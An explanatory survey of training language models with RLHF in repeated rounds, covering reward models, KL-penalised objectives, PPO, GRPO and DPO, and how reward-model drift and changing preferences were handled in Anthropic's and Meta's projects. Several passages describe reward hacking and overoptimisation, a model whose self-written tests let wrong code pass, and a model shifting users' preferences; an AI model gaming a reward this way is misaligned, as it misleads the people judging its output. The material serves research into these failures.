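# Training language models in repeated rounds against a learned reward, and whether this keeps up with changing human preferences

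## How a language model is trained against a learned reward, and what can change between rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every response it could write, then draws one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns these probabilities. Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities so that responses with a high score, called the reward, come up more often. Nobody can write down a formula that scores most of what people want from a chatbot, so developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers. Each of these human judgements is called a comparison. The reward model can score millions of responses, far more than the thousands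 people can read.

In each round of training, developers collect comparisons, update the reward model, and train the policy against it. They often run several rounds. By the second round, the policy writes different responses from those the reward model learned on. People's preferences may also have changed, either independently or because of what the model has shown them. These changes call for different remedies, but they can look the same.

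### Early history, 2017 to 2020

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the loop for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long while the policy kept playing and the reward model was repeatedly refitted. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to those from a policy whose reward model had seen only the original model's output (71% of the time according to the paper's introduction,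 64% according to its results). The fresh data made no difference for continuing a story in a cheerful style. Constant retraining was also hard to debug and let bad labels through, so the team recommended collecting a batch of labels, fitting the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then repeating the process. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this approach and eventually collected about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. The team kept changing its procedures as labels accumulated, so the rounds were not identical.

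### From comparisons to a score

A comparison says which response won. Reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

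Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

To fit the scores, developers take a copy of a language model, replace its last layer with one that puts out a single number, and minimise the loss

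$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{won}}) - r(x,y_{\text{lost}})\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons. Say the reward model puts one response ahead by 1. If the labeller agrees, the loss is 0.31; if the labeller picks the other response, it is 1.31. Training pushes scores apart where labellers agree and pulls them together where they split. If they split 73 to 27, the gap settles at 1.

A large gap in this formula means that people reliably choose the response, not that it is much better. A tiny improvement that everyone notices produces a large gap. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who made a judgement or when, so if people preferred one response in January and the other in June, the fitted score will be some average of the two preferences.

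The zero point, by contrast, is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change any prediction, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that it doesn't change the best policy either.

### Reward minus a price for moving

The reward model only approximates human judgement. If developers train the policy just to maximise the reward model's score, and train it hard enough, the policy will learn to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly rates highly. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert describes the typical course, in which real quality first rises with the score and then falls while the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation.

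So the standard objective has a second part:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the policy often writes things the reference model almost never would. The developer sets β, the penalty per unit of divergence.

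Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. There is newer evidence that the penalty helps. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge. Its win rate against a set of fixed answers rose from 26% to 44% without the penalty and to 53% with it. Their own substitute, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, reached 59%. Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer, but doing so is riskier with a learned reward.

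The objective has an exact solution, and most of what follows rests on it:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take each response's reference probability, multiply it by exp(reward/β), then divide everything by the total Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) has a short derivation. Treat the probability of each response as a free number, differentiate the objective, and add a constant λ to enforce that the numbers sum to 1. At the maximum,

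$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for π gives the formula. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. A large β weakens the evidence, so the policy stays close to the prior. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model could produce. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero regardless of its reward.

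### Three responses

Suppose the prompt is a question about descaling a kettle, and the model can answer in only three ways: a single line, a short paragraph explaining the method, or a list full of emoji. The reference model mostly writes the single line. The reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the paragraph higher than the single line and the emoji list highest.

| Response | Reference probability | Learned reward | Policy with β = 1 | Policy with β = 0.25 |
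|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Paragraph | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Emoji list | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. With β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the emoji list gets almost all of the probability.

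Average learned reward is 0.50 for the reference model, 1.06 for the β = 1 policy and 1.94 for the β = 0.25 policy, out of a possible 2. The β = 1 policy stays well below 2 because training maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty. At β = 1, a policy that wrote only emoji lists would get a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 2.30, for a net of −0.30. The unchanged reference model nets 0.50, and the β = 1 policy in the table nets 0.77, the highest net possible.

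### How PPO, GRPO and DPO get there

Z is easy to compute by hand with three responses, but a real model has more possible responses than any computer could enumerate, so Z can't be computed exactly and training has to use samples.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for robots and games, goes as follows when developers apply it to a language model:

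1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The training program also subtracts, for every token (a word or piece of a word), β times the log of how much likelier the policy makes that token than the reference model does.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates what score to expect at each point in the response. How much better or worse things turned out than this estimate is the advantage.
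4. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage likelier and tokens with a negative one less likely, going over the same batch several times.
5. It throws the batch away and returns to the first step with the updated policy.

Several passes over one batch can overshoot badly, and PPO's distinctive device is a brake on that. For each token it takes the ratio ρ of the new probability to the probability at the time of writing, and maximises

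$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. A good token that started at 10% earns nothing more once it passes 12%. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

The clip limits how far the policy moves from its recent version, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative drift by penalizing divergence from a fixed reference policy.

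Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses (64 in that work). The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. In the kettle example, a group of ten in the reference proportions would hold six single lines, three paragraphs and one emoji list. The average reward is 0.5, and the advantages are −0.75, 0.75 and 2.24 respectively. Training therefore reinforces the emoji list most strongly, although it appeared only once.

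GRPO also adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), this gives a biased estimate of the penalty's gradient, though training with it was stable.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, showed that GRPO settles on a different policy from the solution above. Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about how large the reward differences are. With groups of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. The penalty also behaves like the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. Removing the division and correcting the penalty restores the standard solution. PPO runs can also fall short of that solution. Ziegler and colleagues could compute the best possible policy for a toy task, and their PPO runs only roughly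 reached it, though longer training closed most of the gap. The table therefore describes the target of training, which real runs approach to varying degrees.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. It turns the solution around. If the best policy is the reference times exp(r/β) over Z, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

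The awkward Z is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{won}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{won}}|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{lost}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{lost}}|x)}\right)$$

The table confirms this. With β = 1, the emoji list became 3.43 times as likely as before and the paragraph 1.26 times. The logarithms are 1.23 and 0.23, and their difference is 1, which equals the gap in learned reward. Each training step takes one comparison or a batch of them, raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, making larger changes where the policy currently has the order wrong. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, usually written by an older model, so a second round needs a new set.

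### When people change their minds

Some months later, people have grown tired of emoji lists. The prompt and the three responses are the same, but the *true reward*, the score that would reproduce people's actual choices, is now −1 for the emoji list. It is still 0 for the single line and 1 for the paragraph.

Average true reward is now 0.04 for the β = 1 policy and −0.89 for the β = 0.25 policy. Both are worse than the reference model, which was not trained on any preferences and gets 0.20. The β = 0.25 policy, which had followed people's wishes most closely, is by far the worst. The old reward model does not reflect this change and still gives that policy 1.94.

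The developer collects new comparisons, corrects the reward model to 0, 1 and −1, and trains again with β = 1. The outcome depends heavily on the reference model. If training starts from the original reference, the policy writes emoji lists 3% of the time and its average reward is 0.54. If training starts from the concentrated policy and uses it as the new reference, the policy still writes emoji lists 71% of the time and its average reward is −0.42. The corrected rewards shift the odds toward the paragraph by a factor of e², about 7.4, but the old policy's odds were 18 to 1 in favor of the emoji list. A second round of the same kind raises the average reward to 0.50.

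This is a realistic choice. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at every iteration and retrains the reward model on new samples plus 10% of old data. Going back to the original is not always better. If the developer had used β = 1 in the first round and started the second from that policy, the result would be 0.63, higher than 0.54, because the first round also trained the policy to write a paragraph rather than a single line, which is still preferred.

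Resetting the reference policy each round also weakens the penalty over the whole series. Ackermann and colleagues show that k rounds with penalty β, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, have the same optimum as one run with penalty β/k, provided the reward stays the same. Four rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same optimum as one run at β = 1/4, which is the policy that writes emoji lists 95% of the time.

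That equivalence concerns the optimum, and actual training runs need not follow it. The same team ran experiments on Reddit summaries, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with resets, 78% of its summaries beat the human-written ones, compared with 62% for the best fixed penalty they tried. Resets brought no improvement for one of the four models they tested. They attribute the gains to long training between resets, which settles the policy in regions where the reward model is more accurate. The simulated judge's preferences stayed fixed, however, so the result doesn't show how well resets work when people's preferences change.

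### Distribution shift, preference drift and preference influence

A developer who measures −0.89 knows that something is wrong with the emoji lists. The number is compatible with at least three histories.

In the first case, people never liked emoji lists, and the reward model was wrong about them. This is an example of **distribution shift**, a change in the prompts or responses that the reward model must score, compared with those it learned on. The reference model writes an emoji list one time in ten, so if the developer draws pairs of responses from it at random, only 6% of them compare an emoji list with a paragraph. The reward model therefore had little evidence about this comparison, but training then raised emoji lists to 95% of the output. In a real model, training may favor responses that the reference model almost never wrote. Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels throughout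 training for this reason. Many new users asking new kinds of questions can also cause distribution shift by changing the prompts.

**Preference drift** is a change in what people prefer, as in the example above. People liked emoji lists in January and disliked them in June, and the reward model matched their preferences in January. This can happen even if the policy doesn't change, since the unchanged reference model also fell from 0.50 to 0.20.

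With **preference influence**, people's preferences also change, but the model causes the change. For example, people tire of emoji lists because 95% of the answers they get are emoji lists. If only one in ten answers were an emoji list, they might still like them.

New comparisons can expose distribution shift if they cover what the policy writes now. Asking people about the old pairs again would not help here, since they would give the same answers. But sampling only from the current policy produces few pairs that contrast different kinds of response. With the concentrated policy, nine pairs in ten contain two emoji lists, and only one in ten compares an emoji list with a paragraph. With the β = 1 policy, one pair in four makes that comparison. Stiennon and colleagues drew their summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written references and various baselines, which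 keeps such contrasts in the data.

Drift calls for the opposite test: the same prompt and the same two responses, at a later date. If the emoji list beat the paragraph 73% of the time in January and wins 12% of the time in June, opinion has moved. Fresh comparisons of new responses will push the reward model in the right direction either way, but they leave open what to do with the old data. Under distribution shift the old judgements are still correct and worth keeping. Under drift they mislead. Pool equal numbers of January and June judgements, and the emoji list wins 43% of the time overall, so the reward model will put it only 0.3 below the paragraph when the true gap is 2. (Giving recent judgements more weight is one response to this.)

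Repeat tests are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four responses themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers on 46% of the summaries and 38% of the cheerful continuations. A single reversed judgment is therefore weak evidence of changed preferences, and a switch to a different labelling firm could be mistaken for a change in public taste. The team sent 5% of its queries to five labellers each to measure disagreement, and a developer looking for drift would need to do something similar at both dates.

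Comparisons alone can show that people's opinions have changed, but not whether the model changed them. To find that out, the developer needs a second group of people, who have not used the model or have used a different version of it, to judge the same pairs at the same time. If this group's opinion of emoji lists has fallen just as much, the model is probably not the cause. In this case, the developer can at least see the change as a falling score. If heavy exposure had instead made people fonder of emoji lists, each new batch of comparisons would favour them a little more, and the developer would see a policy that pleases people better with each round.

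## Weekly retraining at Anthropic and the five versions of Llama 2

Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 each described training a large chat assistant in repeated rounds. To deal with distribution shift, both companies kept showing labellers the newest policy's outputs and retraining.

### Anthropic, 2022

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers from two online job platforms chatted with a model and asked for help with any task that text could handle. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The team told them that lying isn't helpful and otherwise left them to their own idea of a good answer. (Anthropic's researchers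 agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.)

The comparisons came from three sources, because the team kept replacing the models that the workers talked to:

| Who wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| The starting model, showing only the best-scored of several tries (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
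| Policies from reinforcement learning, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The last column shows how often one reward model, trained on all the data, picked the response that people preferred in comparisons it had not seen. Its accuracy fell as the responses got better.

The reward models were reliable on ordinary pairs of responses. Those trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, meaning that when the scores implied a 73% chance that people would prefer a response, people chose it about 73% of the time. But accuracy fell when the team looked only at pairs in which both responses scored highly, and it fell further as they raised the score threshold. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: two good answers differ in subtler ways than a good and a bad one, the data contained few excellent answers to learn from, and two high scores tend to be close together,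 so the pairs are nearly tied. More data would fix the shortage of excellent answers, but probably only part of the other two problems.

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy into this region. To see what happens there, the team split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and used the second to check the scores. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign of overoptimisation. The score also rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in score required about four times the divergence.

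The data lacked high-scoring responses, which a policy trained for high scores would produce. The team therefore trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare that policy's responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and repeated the process.

In each cycle, the team trained a new reward model on old and new comparisons together, then trained a new policy from the same starting model as before. This corresponds to going back to the original reference in the kettle example. An old policy could therefore influence the next one only through the data. The KL penalty barely constrained the policies. At β = 0.001, a divergence of 100 lowered the reward by only 0.1, and the team thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

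Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses more alike, which is bad for collecting comparisons. The team therefore showed workers several policies at once, from different points in training and from different cycles. This also let the team compare old and new versions directly.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the weekly cycles to one trained without the third source. But it had about 20% more data behind it and better training settings, so the team ran a fairer test. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, all from the starting model. The other's learned from about 15,000 from each of the three sources, so the total was the same, and so were the settings. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. (The paper plots the two policies' ratings over the course of training and does not reduce the margin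 to one percentage.)

This is good evidence that newer data is more useful than the same amount of old data. It is weaker evidence for the weekly cycle itself, since a third of the mixture came from picking the best of several responses by the starting model, with no reinforcement learning. The workforce also changed, and the team suspected that its labellers improved over time. If so, some of the gain came from better labelling. The people who scored the final comparison may also have had more in common with the later labellers than with the first ones, in which case a small drift in preferences would also have favoured the mixture.

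Even the last reward model overestimated how much people would like the later policies. Much of this error came from the prompts. During training, a policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had written. When crowdworkers talked to the models under test, those models wrote every reply, so their earlier replies became part of the prompt. When the team scored these conversations instead, a significant part of the error disappeared.

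Training for harmlessness went less well. Earlier in the project, policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Workers had always picked the worse reply, so the reward model learned what to avoid but almost nothing about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like, and it scored flat refusals very highly. The weekly cycles collected no harmlessness comparisons. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

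### Llama 2, 2023

Meta worked on a much larger scale. Its labellers produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The last three batches made up 45% of the total, so simply pooling all the data already gave more weight to recent judgements.

The labellers wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two different versions of the model, and marked how much better the winner was on a four-step scale. Ordinary comparisons leave out how much better the winner is, so Meta used these marks to subtract a margin m from the score gap in the loss:

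$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{won}}) - r(x,y_{\text{lost}}) - m\big)$$

The margin m was 3 for pairs labeled "significantly better" and 0 for near ties, so the reward model had to score clear winners further above the responses they beat. Accuracy on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%.

Meta's team warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is trained on responses from the new policy, so they collected comparisons with the latest version before each new round of training. They gave no figure for the loss. It would be hard to measure by comparing accuracy from one batch to the next, because near ties became much more common as the model improved. The final helpfulness reward model was right on only 54.7% of near ties, compared with 80.7% of pairs where labellers saw a significant difference, so accuracy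 would have fallen even if the reward model had not got worse. The prompts also got harder, because Meta asked labellers to start with simple ones and work up. Testing last month's reward model and this month's on the same new batch would separate the reward model's degradation from these other effects.

The Llama 2 team trained five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, they used only **rejection sampling**, in which they generated K responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward-model score, and fine-tuned the model to imitate the kept responses. After V4, they also ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling produced. Anthropic had earlier used the same selection method to choose which responses crowdworkers saw.

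Rejection sampling needs no β, because K sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. In the kettle example, the reference model writes an emoji list one time in ten, and the reward model scores it highest. With K = 4, the selected response is an emoji list 34% of the time, the same share as for the β = 1 policy. With K = 16, the share is 81%.

Rejection sampling draws many responses per prompt from one fixed policy, whereas PPO draws fewer from a policy that changes during training. The difference shrinks over repeated versions, since each version supplies the samples for the next. Meta sampled only from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its responses. PPO took between 18 and 37 hours for the largest model (200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each), whereas the labelling took months.

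Through V3, each version was trained only on samples from the version just before it. V3 improved overall but was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. Meta's team found this by reading the output and connected it with forgetting, the loss of behaviour learned earlier. From V4 on, they added the best samples from all earlier versions. They report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but again give no figures.

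A remark elsewhere in *Llama 2* suggests how the rhymes got lost. The team mentions starting from the base model for each new version. If so, a skill could pass from V2 to V3 only through V2's winning samples, and anything that V2 rarely did well would fade, even if the reward model still valued it. Bringing back old samples repairs that, provided that the winners of earlier months are still what people want. For rhyming this is a safe bet. For tone or formatting it might not be. (A later simulation, with a large model as the judge, tested the starting point and the mixing of data separately.)

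The Llama 2 team mostly used its newest reward model to choose among candidates within a version, which risks rewarding whatever that model gets wrong. They checked it against a second reward model trained on a broad set of public comparisons, saw no divergence, and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. That is plausible, but two reward models can make the same mistakes, as Bai and colleagues caution about their own split-data test. The comparison with ChatGPT also depended on the judge. With GPT-4 judging, the latest version won more than 60% of the time. Human raters, using a different and larger set of prompts, found the 70-billion-parameter model about equal to ChatGPT, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties, leaving 32.5% losses.

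### What changed between rounds and what did not

In both projects the policy changed and the data grew, but the developers meant the standard for judging responses to stay the same. Anthropic kept relying on its workers' own sense of what was helpful. Meta had guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and the instructions it deliberately changed were about which prompts to write. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing such rounds with public data, likewise attributes their success to new comparisons covering responses that the old ones missed.

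Both companies kept every old comparison, which makes sense if the standard for judging responses stays fixed. Their results therefore show that repeated rounds can keep a reward model accurate while the policy changes, but not that they can keep up with people who change their minds, because neither company asked labellers to judge the same pairs again months later.

One hint that the preferences of Anthropic's labellers did change is that ratings of the early models were closer together than in a previous study, in which workers had compared similar models. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a different way of sampling responses. But they also mention that the pool of workers had changed, and that the workers might have come to expect more because they had mostly been talking to better models by then. That last possibility would be preference influence, since the trained policies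 would have raised the workers' standards for everything they rated afterwards. The team had no reason to investigate it, and the numbers are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Llama 3's six rounds, 2024

Meta also trained Llama 3 in repeated rounds, but changed much of the procedure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. In each, labellers compared responses from several current models and sometimes edited the best one to improve it, which gave a ranking of three responses. The team trained a reward model, used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 responses per prompt, fine-tuned on those responses, and finished with DPO. They also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. They dropped the margin from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the data grew.

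Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, after removing those with similar responses. For DPO it used mainly the latest batches to limit distribution shift, since these came from the best recent models and so resembled what the current policy would write. If people's preferences had also been changing, DPO would have trained the policy mainly on their newer judgements, while the reward model that chose the fine-tuning examples would have averaged old and new ones.

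Emoji lists are a fairly realistic example. In the early rounds, the team noticed too many emoji, exclamation marks and apologies in its training data, which was mostly written by models. The team wrote rules to remove or alter these examples, rather than waiting for new comparisons to correct the habits, and limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry". In later rounds, it also gave the model written instructions about tone and format when generating candidates for rejection sampling. So some of the changes between rounds came directly from the developers' own view of good style.

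The loop had another limit in coding, where training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own answers did not help and could even make it worse. This training became useful once the team ran the code. A program checked each answer for errors and ran it against tests, the model revised what failed, and only conversations that passed every check went into the training data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The signal no longer depended on anyone's taste, but passing the tests did not guarantee that a solution was correct, because the model had written the tests too.

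### Rewards that a program can check

Since then, many developers have moved much of their reinforcement learning to tasks of this kind, where a program checks whether a final answer matches or a test passes. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, lists its advantages: the program returns the same score every time with almost no compute, there is no second model to run, and the program is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. The guide advises making tasks checkable wherever possible and using learned rewards for things like open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly can't check.

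Some developers need no preference training for this stage. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning system trained by reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and presents this as simpler and cheaper than RLHF. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every one of Mellum2's prompts has a programmatic check, so its developers never had to train a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the signal.

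NVIDIA, the chipmaker, still uses human preferences to train several of its open models, but gives them a smaller role. Post-training for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) began with fine-tuning on examples, followed by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, and then RLHF. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA calls training on checkable rewards the primary stage. It is followed by a separate stage for software engineering, and then by RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. These successive stages use different rewards, whereas Anthropic's weekly cycles and Llama 3's rounds repeated the same stage with new judgements.

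*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) goes further and combines chat and safety with mathematics and code in a single stage of verifiable rewards, using refreshed training data. How a program would verify that a conversation is pleasant isn't obvious, so the label doesn't show how far learned judges have been replaced. Reports from NVIDIA and a few smaller projects also don't establish what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google now do. Preference rounds continued at Meta, which later took a chat model for its social apps through fifteen versions.

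Checkable rewards remove part of the original problem. Whether the answer to a sum is correct does not depend on which policy produced it or on people's preferences, so nobody has to collect new judgements of it each week. Tone, length, formatting and tact still require new human judgements, and people are also most likely to change their minds about these.

They don't remove forgetting, however, and developers have found different ways to deal with it. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* on all its checkable tasks together, apart from the slow software-engineering ones, partly so that progress on one would not undo another. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, took the opposite route in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained more than ten specialist models separately, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then had a single student learn from all of them by minimising

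$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where π is the student, π_i is one of the specialists and w_i is that specialist's weight. Here the KL divergence draws the student towards its teachers instead of holding it near its starting point. The student writes the responses itself and learns how each teacher would have continued them, so the lessons concern what it currently does. DeepSeek reports that this avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixing everything in one run of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA also ends the training of the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) by merging several teachers into one student. With such a set-up a developer could, in principle, retrain only the teacher for conversation when people's tastes change, and leave the one for mathematics alone.

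## Four rounds of training against a simulated human judge

Anthropic and Meta could not track the true quality of their policies closely, because each measurement meant paying people to read more responses. To plot quality over a whole training run, researchers usually replace the people with a large reward model and call its score the gold reward. The large model picks the better response in each pair, and a smaller reward model, called the proxy, learns from those choices. The policy trains against the proxy, and researchers can measure the gold reward of anything it writes.

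### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of responses and always picked the one it scored higher. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

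The team then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, without a KL penalty, and tracked its average gold reward R as it moved away from the starting policy. A simple curve fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

R is zero for the starting policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constant a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains wear off. (The formula can't hold at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.) To find the peak, set the slope, a − b log d − b, to zero:

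$$d^* = e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

The curve returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where d is e times, and the KL divergence 7.4 times, its value at the peak. A policy trained that far has lost everything it gained, while its proxy score has kept rising.

For example, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 0.74, when d = e² ≈ 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

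| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward with b = 0.1 | Gold reward with b = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 55 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| 600 | −0.49 | 1.08 |

Gao and colleagues found that a hardly changes with the size of the proxy, while b shrinks as the proxy grows. In the table, cutting b by a fifth moves the peak from 55 nats to 245 and raises its height from 0.74 to 1.25. Because the peak is so sensitive to b, a developer with only human labels and no gold model would struggle to calculate when to stop.

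The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't help either. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run early. But the penalty clearly helped in the newer experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. The two results can both be true if the penalty mainly helps runs that nobody stops at the right moment. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

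For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one, the curve is d(a − bd). The team chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement-learning curve also has some outside support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

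### What the curve predicts for repeated rounds

A proxy's score can exceed the gold reward for two reasons. The first is noise. If the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, then half of any rise in the score is real and half is noise. Gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the score, so this noise can't produce a peak. The second reason is that the policy starts to write text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect the second effect to be mostly responsible for b.

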